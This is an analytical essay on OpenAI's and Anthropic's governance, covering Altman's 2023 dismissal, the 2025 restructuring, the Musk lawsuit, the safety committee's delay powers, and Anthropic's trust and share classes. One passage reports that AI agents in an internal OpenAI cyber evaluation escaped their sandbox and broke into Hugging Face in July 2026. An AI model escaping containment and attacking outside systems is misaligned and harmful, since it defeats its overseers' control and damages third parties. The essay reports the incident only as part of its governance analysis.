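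Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had long considered removing Altman but hadn't thought it feasible while most of the board was obviously friendly with Altman, which was no longer the case after the board departures.

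The three outside directors asked Sutskever for supporting material. He sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email and recommended dismissing Altman. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them.

### From 17 to 22 November

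On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman. They told him minutes before the public announcement, which stated that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. Murati became interim chief executive. Nadella had no advance notice and never got a clear explanation, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’*

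Altman's allies immediately began working to reverse his dismissal. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be contrary to the mission. According to Sutskever, who disagreed with her, Toner answered that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

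That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic saw practical obstacles. The plan resembled the Charter's promise to join forces with a careful rival, but a leadership crisis prompted it, and there was no sign that anyone was about to build AGI.

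On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati reportedly wanted to rehire both men. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

Microsoft responded on Monday by hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new research team and offering to take on other OpenAI staff, according to Calcalist. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned.

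The employees also stood to make money by selling their shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman would return as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman would get his board seat back, and Altman would accept an investigation into his conduct. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

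Microsoft had some influence over who would join the board. Nadella testified that he had objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. He had also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined in 2024. He said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. California Insider reported that Musk's lawyer pressed Altman at the trial on whether he had made his return conditional on the old board's removal and Nadella's approval of a new one.

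A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had concluded Altman's behavior "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. That finding doesn't settle whether the old directors were entitled to remove him. OpenAI released no written report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. The lawyers also reported to directors who had gained their seats in the deal that brought Altman back.

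### Did money and the threat to leave defeat the board?

This explanation fits the order of events well. The directors had the votes on Friday and still had them on Monday, but in between they learned that almost nobody at the company would work for them. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign much more believable, because they could leave without risking unemployment or having to find a new laboratory.

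Microsoft had strong reasons to make that offer. Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't afford to build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself, so it had diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams and taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI". It therefore couldn't easily let its main supplier of models collapse.

The offer also made it pointless for the board to hold out. If the staff had scattered, the loss of OpenAI might have slowed the race, and Toner's answer to the executives would have had some force. But if most of them had moved to Microsoft together, they would probably have built much the same models, still using Microsoft's computers but no longer under a charity's control. A director who cared only about safety could reasonably have preferred to have Altman at OpenAI rather than at Microsoft.

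It's harder to say how much the employees cared about the money. They stood to lose a large share sale, but also their jobs, their colleagues and a leader many of them liked. Since 97% of employees signed the letter, the signers probably included recent hires with few shares to sell. Some may have signed out of fear. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had been afraid of retaliation if they didn't support Altman.

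Sutskever's case shows how hard it is to separate concern for the company from financial interest. He testified that he changed sides because otherwise "the company would be destroyed", and that he hadn't been worried about losing his shares, which were worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. He may well have been sincere, but signing the employees' letter served both the company's survival and his own stake.

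### What the board did badly

The board's critics think it would have lost even without Microsoft or the tender offer. The journalist Kara Swisher, one of Altman's best-known defenders, thought the board had no legitimate reason to question his candor and called it "a clod of a board". Marcus quotes her and disagrees in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, and thinks later evidence has supported the directors.

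Even Sutskever faulted how the directors handled the dismissal, saying they had rushed because they were inexperienced in board matters. He also seriously misjudged the employees. He hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way about the dismissal, but almost all of them then threatened to leave.

The board made another mistake in handing the company to Murati, who had supplied much of its evidence but didn't support its decision. She testified that Altman had sowed distrust among executives, but also that she wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She said OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. The technology executives Nat Friedman and Alex Wang reportedly declined to run the company before Shear took the job.

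The evidence had gaps. Sutskever's memo named people who could confirm or deny particular incidents, but he hadn't spoken to several of them because, he said, it "didn't occur to me". He had believed what Murati told him, but later thought second-hand knowledge should have been "an invitation for further investigation". If the board had published the memo that weekend, Altman's side could have attacked it on these grounds.

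The directors acted abruptly because they expected Altman to organize against them if he heard of the plan, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal*. They could not have lined up a successor, prepared the staff or reassured Microsoft without telling people who might warn him. Keeping the plan secret helped them win the vote but left them with few allies the next morning.

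Once Altman knew, however, the board no longer had that reason for silence. The directors may have wanted to protect their witnesses, and they were under legal pressure themselves. Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Still, employees were being asked to give up a leader they knew because of a one-line accusation from directors who were mostly strangers to them. An internal memo assuring them that the dismissal was not about "malfeasance" must have made the board's case look weaker.

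A better explanation might not have saved the board's decision. Many of the accusations have since become public, and Altman still runs OpenAI. But employees who hear them years later, at a company worth many times more, face a different choice from those who were asked to trust the board in 2023. It is impossible to know what a full account on the first day would have done, but it could plausibly have split the staff. If, say, 400 people had signed the employees' letter instead of 745, the directors would have had enough staff left to run the company.

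### Was the dispute about safety?

Toner has said that the board dismissed Altman over a lack of trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's technology, according to The Decoder. At the trial she described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candor and resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). No single incident was decisive. The board hadn't asked Altman to hold back a model, so we can't tell from this episode whether it could have stopped a dangerous release.

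Some of the complaints concerned information that a board needs to oversee safety. Toner said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Shivon Zilis, then a board member, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it. Zilis has four children with Musk and works for one of his companies, but Toner, who has no such tie, gave an account that agrees with hers on this point.

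Another complaint, one of the most serious about safety, concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model released shortly before the dismissal. McCauley told the jury that Altman had falsely claimed that the legal department had cleared a launch of the model without review by OpenAI's internal safety board, according to The Next Web. Sutskever, one of the main accusers, made a similar accusation in his memo, based on what Murati had told him. In his deposition, he admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against it.

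Toner also accused Altman of not telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. If she is right, he may not have met the 2019 rules on directors' stakes, which only worked if directors disclosed what they owned.

Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he regretted what he called misunderstandings. He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. In an earlier interview, he said the directors were well-meaning on the whole but the board had been too small and inexperienced. He added that a nonprofit board answers to no one, unlike the board of an ordinary company, which answers to shareholders.

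The best argument for Altman's side is that four directors, relying heavily on one colleague's screenshots, nearly brought down a company of 770, and neither the staff nor the investors had any formal way to appeal. But a board that has to satisfy investors and employees before it acts would give up much of the independence that OpenAI set out to protect in 2019.

The former directors had a good argument for dismissing Altman over his candor. McCauley testified to "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and to growing doubts that the nonprofit was meaningfully overseeing the business just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. A part-time board sees little of a company firsthand. If it can't trust the chief executive on small matters, it can't rely on him to report a worrying test result, so a board that cares about safety may have to act on a lack of candor before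 any dangerous model exists.

In November 2026, Toner said on The Verge's podcast *Decoder* that of course she would vote the same way again, and that the directors had known it would be painful. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reported that she also argued people are in trouble if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants structures that involve more people with more perspectives.

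### Formal power that depends on outside capital and staff

The board's formal protections mostly worked in November 2023. Investors had no vote, three of the four directors who removed Altman were outsiders, and no court reversed the decision. But the protections were meant to stop investors and conflicted directors from overriding the nonprofit's mission, and they gave the board no way to keep employees from leaving or to replace the computing power Microsoft supplied.

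The board's mistakes probably made its defeat quicker and more complete, but it already had little room for error. By 2023, OpenAI needed hundreds of specialists and billions of dollars from Microsoft, and both could go elsewhere in a weekend. A charity that ran a small research group on donations might have survived a clumsy dismissal, because it could have hired new people and carried on.

Dismissing a popular founder is also an unusually hard test of a board's power, because the staff must accept a new leader at once. If the board had blocked a single release instead, employees would have kept their leader, their jobs and most of the value of their shares, so far fewer would have had reason to quit. A board might therefore be able to delay a model even if it can't remove the person who wants to release it. After November 2023, however, an OpenAI chief executive who ignored an order to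 delay a release would have less reason to fear dismissal.

In return for the directors' resignations, Altman had to accept an investigation and stayed off the board for almost four months. The directors might have got more if they had had a successor the staff respected, or evidence they had checked and could publish. Microsoft could have helped most by agreeing beforehand not to hire the staff as a group, but American competition law restricts such agreements, and Microsoft would have had little reason to sign one.

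## What did OpenAI's 2025 restructuring change?

OpenAI's nonprofit still legally controlled the business after November 2023, although most of the directors who had tried to use that control were gone. A year later, OpenAI proposed ending that control. The deal that closed on 28 October 2025 let the nonprofit keep appointing the business's directors and gave it a large block of shares. In exchange, the nonprofit lost its claim to all profits above the caps on investors' returns, and the mission now comes first only in decisions about safety and security.

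### The plan to separate the charity from the business

Under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, a new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. It would also hold shares, which press reports in January 2025 valued at about $30 billion. According to Not For Private Gain, that was between 9% and 19% of OpenAI, depending on the valuation, and the nonprofit would have had no more say over the business than any other minority shareholder.

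The plan would also have ended the states' oversight of OpenAI's business, which they had only because a charity controlled it. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review on 9 October 2024 in response to early news of the plan, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, was also examining it. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

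On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, the board chair, said the decision came after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. Delaware's account more directly credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

Despite the reversal, OpenAI still removed the profit caps. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition makes enormous profits at any one company less likely, but removing the caps still benefits investors if there is any chance that OpenAI will earn more than the caps allowed. OpenAI's need for money was a better argument. Altman expected the company to require hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions, and ordinary shares are easier to understand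 than a separate cap for each investor.

Some objectors wanted more than the May plan offered. OpenAI (2025) answered a petition to Bonta's office in a letter of 15 May, saying that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". But the nonprofit's proposed stake kept growing. OpenAI later promised that the stake would exceed $100 billion, and when the restructuring was completed it was worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the business.

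Part of the rise from $30 billion came from OpenAI's growth. At the October valuation of about $500 billion, a 9% to 19% stake would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion. If the January reports were right, the higher percentage added $35 billion to $85 billion to the value of the charity's stake.

### What OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware

California and Delaware agreed not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI accepted conditions in return. California's conditions are in a contract, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed the day before the deal closed. Delaware attached nearly the same conditions to a Statement of No Objection.

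| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | The Foundation's board alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them, as long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N | The Foundation's board may choose to give up those shares |
| Whose interests count | On safety and security issues, Group directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' money or any other interest | Every other decision falls under the ordinary balancing duty of a PBC |
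| The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | It belongs to the Foundation, oversees safety in development and deployment, has an "effective approval right", and can halt a release that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow | The documents that define its powers are not public |
| Notice to the states | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the Group or a cut in its Class N rights | The attorneys general get time to go to court, but no veto |
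| Separate directors | The SSC's chair stays off the Group's board but may attend its meetings; within a year, a second Foundation director must also serve only on the Foundation's board | All other directors may sit on both boards |
| Reporting | The Group publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff meet California's attorney general quarterly | OpenAI chooses most of what goes into the report |

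The states' biggest gain was the rule on safety decisions, which is now part of the Group's charter. In the example of the two-month delay, the directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the lost $4 billion against the danger. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to do this, and would break the charter if they approved the release to avoid losing the money.

The rule's scope is unclear because OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a safety or security issue. Releasing a dangerous model obviously does. But if the Group cut the computing power for safety research in order to serve more customers, executives could call that a budget decision, and directors could then take profit into account. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other matters in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

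The nonprofit lost a lot of authority in the restructuring, which ended two arrangements from 2019. The mission had come first in every decision, and the nonprofit had reserved the right to govern AGI itself. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the board could in principle have kept AGI off the market if that was best for humanity. If OpenAI builds AGI now, the Foundation has the same powers it has over any other product, which are the SSC's approval and the ability to replace directors.

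Shareholders also gained a way to remove directors. A two-thirds vote can dismiss them, although shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation owned 26% of the shares at completion, so if its shares count in the vote, removing a director over its opposition would take about 90% of the other shares. The Foundation would then name the replacements. The other shareholders are therefore unlikely to take over the board this way, but they could remove a director if nearly all of them agreed.

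State oversight may have become stronger in practice, even though it covers less of what OpenAI does. Before the restructuring, the attorneys general could investigate a breach of the nonprofit's duties if they noticed one. Now they have specific terms to enforce and regular meetings where they can ask questions, and California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review any change that requires notice. OpenAI can't end the memorandum without California's consent. However, California relied entirely on information that OpenAI supplied and declared to be accurate.

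A stock market listing would not necessarily weaken any of this. Selling ordinary shares to the public would not change the Class N shares, and the Group needs the Foundation's written approval to issue most kinds of new stock that could vote on directors. The risk is that investors might refuse to buy unless the Class N rights were changed. The Foundation's board, most of whose members also run the Group, would have to agree to that change.

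### The wording of the mission

Critics also accuse OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website from October 2026, makes this charge and relies on a Fortune article from February of that year. However, OpenAI's agreement with California requires the nonprofit to keep the mission as it stood in its certificate of incorporation, and the Group to adopt the same mission. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), also a critic of OpenAI, found no public change to the mission since the restructuring.

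Both accounts could be true if OpenAI shortened its description of its mission without changing the certificate. Delaware describes the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology", while OpenAI's website omits that last clause. The shorter description doesn't release the directors from any duty. It may affect which goals employees hear about every day, but nobody has shown that it has changed a decision.

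The Group must also publish OpenAI's 2018 Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission, so the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival still stands. An attorney in Delaware's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But Not For Private Gain doubts that the promise legally binds the company, since it isn't in the Group's certificate of incorporation.

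### Who owns what now

The Foundation's shares were worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and it held rights to further shares worth another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). These holdings made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026), which relayed the claim from The New York Times. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion. The Foundation's percentage shrinks whenever OpenAI sells new shares to others, so its stake can rise in dollar value while becoming a smaller part of the company.

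The Foundation's control comes from its Class N shares, so it could sell all its ordinary shares to pay for medical research and still choose the whole board. But the sale would make it easier for the other shareholders to reach a two-thirds majority.

To see what the Foundation gave up, suppose OpenAI's value rises by $100 billion. The Foundation's 26% stake would gain $26 billion, or $22.5 billion if new share sales had reduced the stake to 22.5%. Under the old arrangement, the Foundation would have received the full $100 billion if every investor had already reached the cap on returns. Before that point, it would have received only about $2 billion, based on the roughly 2% of the business it reportedly owned in 2023.

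The nonprofit is therefore better off under the new arrangement unless OpenAI becomes worth much more than the total the caps would have let investors and staff receive. OpenAI has never published that total. For illustration, the table assumes that the caps would have taken effect at a company value of $2 trillion, and that the nonprofit owned 2% of the value below that.

| OpenAI's value | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's part at 26% |
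|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $40 billion | $520 billion |
| $2.65 trillion | $690 billion | $690 billion |
| $5 trillion | $3.04 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The two arrangements break even when the company is worth about a third more than the true total, whatever that total is. The comparison leaves out the caps' reported growth of 20% a year, which would have raised the break-even point each year. It also leaves out new share sales, which lower the figures in the last column.

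The Foundation also regained a claim to some of the gains from extreme success through a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. It will receive them only if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. The number of shares rises with the price. OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" but has not disclosed how much.

Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed, which could bias the SSC's release decisions. The warrant probably has little influence on any one decision. Its value depends on the share price in 2040, and a two-month delay in 2027 would hardly affect that unless OpenAI permanently lost its place in the market as a result. The ordinary shares have a more immediate effect. If a delay costs OpenAI $4 billion, a charity with a 26% stake loses about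 $1 billion, compared with $80 million for one with a 2% stake.

Directors may not consider that loss when they decide on safety. But the Foundation spends its money on the mission, so a director could convince herself that a higher share price also serves the mission by paying for more medical research. The agreement doesn't say whether this reasoning is allowed.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, seeking to reverse its for-profit conversion, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and win tens of billions of dollars in damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. At trial he claimed that the two men had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years and accused them of turning it into a moneymaking business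 behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Asked about the charge that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity", Altman said it was "difficult to even wrap my head around that framing". He argued that only a for-profit structure could raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations had no conditions attached and that Musk's lawsuit was an attempt to hurt a competitor of his company, xAI.

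On 18 May 2026, a jury of nine took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. OpenAI had argued that any harm came before the cutoff date for each claim, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, according to The American Bazaar. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely (Fortune, 2026).

Under the verdict form, the jurors had to stop once they found that a claim was filed too late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors or whether Microsoft had helped. They also didn't decide OpenAI's defense that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. OpenAI won the case, but the court didn't find that its conversion was lawful or that the charity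 got a fair price.

Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026). He couldn't appeal immediately because other claims in the same case were still open. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By about October she had not done so, and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case. By then the remaining dispute was mostly about competition. Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of shutting out rivals, and OpenAI has brought counterclaims. A court-appointed mediator was trying to settle all of it.

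### Did the charity get a fair deal?

No court has answered this question. The critics' best argument is that the old right to excess profits was a kind of insurance. If AI comes to do most of the world's work, a few companies may earn more than any business in history while many people lose their income. The caps would have sent OpenAI's excess profits to a charity in that situation, when the public would need them most. A fixed percentage pays the charity more in ordinary times but much less in the extreme case the founders were worried about.

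OpenAI's defenders can answer that the nonprofit might never have received any profits above the caps on investors' returns. The caps were rising, and the nonprofit couldn't spend profits that might arrive decades later or not at all. A claim on all of the excess is also worth nothing if investors refuse to fund the company on those terms. Taylor (2025) made the point about timing in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Foundation plans to start with $25 billion for curing diseases and technical work to limit AI's risks.

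The Foundation has so far spent little of its new wealth. It gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, most of it before the deal closed. In March 2026 it made its first full-time hires and announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. That is about half a percent of its holdings. The law requires private foundations to spend around 5%, which would be $10 billion. The longer the Foundation holds its wealth without spending it, the weaker the case for having exchanged a distant claim for present wealth, though a new charity needs time to learn to spend well and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly.

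Official scrutiny of the price gives OpenAI some support. Delaware hired an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze the transaction, and then let it go ahead. California decided not to object, relying partly on OpenAI's representation that the terms were fair or reasonable for the nonprofit. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation, because they would need the caps and the terms of the warrant. Not For Private Gain thinks the new stake is unlikely to match what the charity gave up, but says it would be pleased with the outcome if it did.

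The Foundation has less control than the nonprofit had in 2019 but more than the grant-making body OpenAI proposed in 2024, so each side can choose the comparison that suits it. The one time the nonprofit's earlier powers were seriously tested, the board could not make its dismissal of Altman last. A narrower power that staff and investors accept might protect the public better than a broader one they can override, but only if the people who hold it are independent and willing to use it.

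### Who sits on the two boards?

In mid-2026, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the Group's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the SSC. In July, OpenAI added the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. In September, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the Foundation's board. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now serve on both boards.

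The Foundation's main power over the business is to remove the Group's directors. Nine of the eleven people who would vote on removing the whole Group board also sit on that board. Outside lawyers and the Group's own compliance chief jointly give these nine mandatory annual training on their separate duties to each board.

OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", and this argument has some merit. In 2023 the outside directors complained that management had not kept them informed. Someone who sits on both boards sees the business's plans and accounts as they develop, while a separate charity board would depend more on what executives chose to share. Kolter's arrangement is a compromise, since he receives everything the Group's board regularly gets but owes no duty to its shareholders. OpenAI could give more Foundation directors the same position. OpenAI did not answer when the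 news organization CalMatters asked what would preserve the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before the deadline for a second separate director. His appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's version of the term, which requires two Foundation directors who don't sit on the Group's board. California's version calls for "at least one current NFP director", and if that means someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025, a newcomer like Christiano wouldn't qualify. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, which gives OpenAI poor marks, accepts that his appointment met the requirement. It also suggests the appointment was a public relations move, because OpenAI was being criticized at the time for a serious security incident.

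Christiano's own statement is an odd fit for public relations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, while warning that the figures only express his own beliefs. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it considerably, and he was encouraged by how seriously other directors took the problem. But he stressed that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

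### Directors' other interests

A majority of the Group's directors must be independent, meaning they are not managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides who meets that standard. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, but several others do business with it. According to Not For Private Gain, Vélez and Vince run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website.

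*OpenAI Report Card* lists larger interests and calls them a pattern of self-dealing. The sources behind its claims vary:

| Person | Interest | Where the claim comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | More than $2 billion in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI | News reports of a court filing in the Musk case |
| Sam Altman | About $1.7 billion of that in Helion, a fusion energy company in talks to sell power to OpenAI | GeekWire for the stake, TechCrunch for the talks |
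| Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo | Shares in the chip company Cerebras, which got a $20 billion contract about two months after the agreement with California | Documents that came out in the Musk case, according to the website |
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra, an OpenAI business partner | A letter to which the website links |

A charge of self-dealing needs evidence that someone steered a contract or voted on one while holding a stake. These interests show only who could gain from OpenAI's contracts. Cerebras might have won its order on price and speed alone. But three people with influence at OpenAI stood to profit from the order, and OpenAI hasn't published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders can't tell whether they recused themselves.

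At the trial, Altman also admitted that he had an indirect stake in OpenAI through an investment by the startup incubator Y Combinator, although he had told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity. Tech Brew reported that the trial's allegations had led to a House Oversight Committee inquiry, and that Republican attorneys general wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission to review his investments. His lawyers complained of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

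Directors' stakes in OpenAI's suppliers also matter for safety. A director who owns shares in a company that sells chips or electricity to OpenAI has a financial reason to favor growth, even if he owns no part of OpenAI.

### Has the safety committee ever delayed a release?

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified on 12 May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee also held models back on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain quotes the testimony from the trial transcript and counts it in OpenAI's favor.

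Kolter's sworn account is the best public evidence that the SSC has real power. OpenAI hasn't said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders can't tell how much the delays hurt the business. The lack of pushback could mean that executives accept the committee's authority even when its decisions hurt the business, or that the committee has only asked for delays that do little harm. Nothing in the public record shows the committee permanently blocking a model or ordering a long delay against management's wishes.

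The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that they have their own staff. The Group must supply the personnel and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what that means, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore demand that the Group provide engineers to check the company's test results. But the Foundation's leaders may not see that as its job. At the trial, Taylor described the Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

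The security incident of July 2026 tested a different part of the committee's role. AI agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation escaped their confined environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's responders had connected suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, after patching an internal server that the agents had crashed.

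The power to halt releases could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had not released the models. The SSC also has authority over model development, so it could have stepped in earlier if it had known of the warning signs. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the agents before the attack.

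## Does Anthropic's structure protect its safety goals better?

The OpenAI Foundation has a large financial stake in the business it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic instead lets a small group with no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors. This protects Anthropic's safety goals well against outside investors but less well against the seven founders, who gained a new block of votes just before the stock market listing in November 2026 and can abolish the group under certain conditions.

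### The trust as Anthropic designed it in 2023

Anthropic's reasoning started from harm to outsiders. When it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it wrote that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over terms, but the general public can't. Although the directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public's interests, they answer only to stockholders. Anthropic therefore set out to create "a different kind of stockholder" that would hold directors accountable for public benefit as well as profit.

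The trust has five trustees. At first their Class T shares let them fill one of five board seats, and that number rose to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The company must also notify them before taking certain steps that would significantly change its business.

The trust has the same purpose as the company, according to Morley and colleagues, who helped draft the arrangement. Trustees have to see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of people its conduct affects, so they are not supposed to put safety ahead of everything else. Anthropic wanted them to concentrate on extreme risks and didn't expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. For instance, they could make sure that executives had reason to test future models for catastrophic dangers instead of trying to be first to market.

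Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; Jason Matheny of the research organization RAND; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees, but the company has no vote. The short terms make it easy to drop a trustee for doing no work or for annoying the others.

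Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need. The company may refuse, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Trustees should be able to request a safety team's unexplained test results, but they would have to know there was something to ask about.

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to change it if it failed. The trustees could change it by agreement with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. Under a "failsafe", a large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said the required supermajority would rise over time, as the company learned from experience and the stakes grew.

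*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis on the website AI Lab Watch, quotes two alternative voting thresholds from the company's pre-listing charter. One required a set proportion of the founders' voting stock, half of the stock from the 2021 funding round, and 75% of the votes of later preferred investors. The other required 85% of all votes, excluding the trust's. The analysis calls Anthropic's public description "odd and misleading" if it refers to these terms, but says it may refer to the separate trust agreement instead.

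### The five classes of stock

The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 divides its common stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors; generally nothing else | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven founders own | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors | None |
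| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | One vote per share on general matters | Full |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mostly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires it | Same as Class A |

Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale of shares closed on 20 November, so the new arrangement is now in force. The 2023 charter let later investors elect one director of their own, but that seat appears to be gone. The three directors whom the trust doesn't choose are now all elected by a general vote that the founders can decide.

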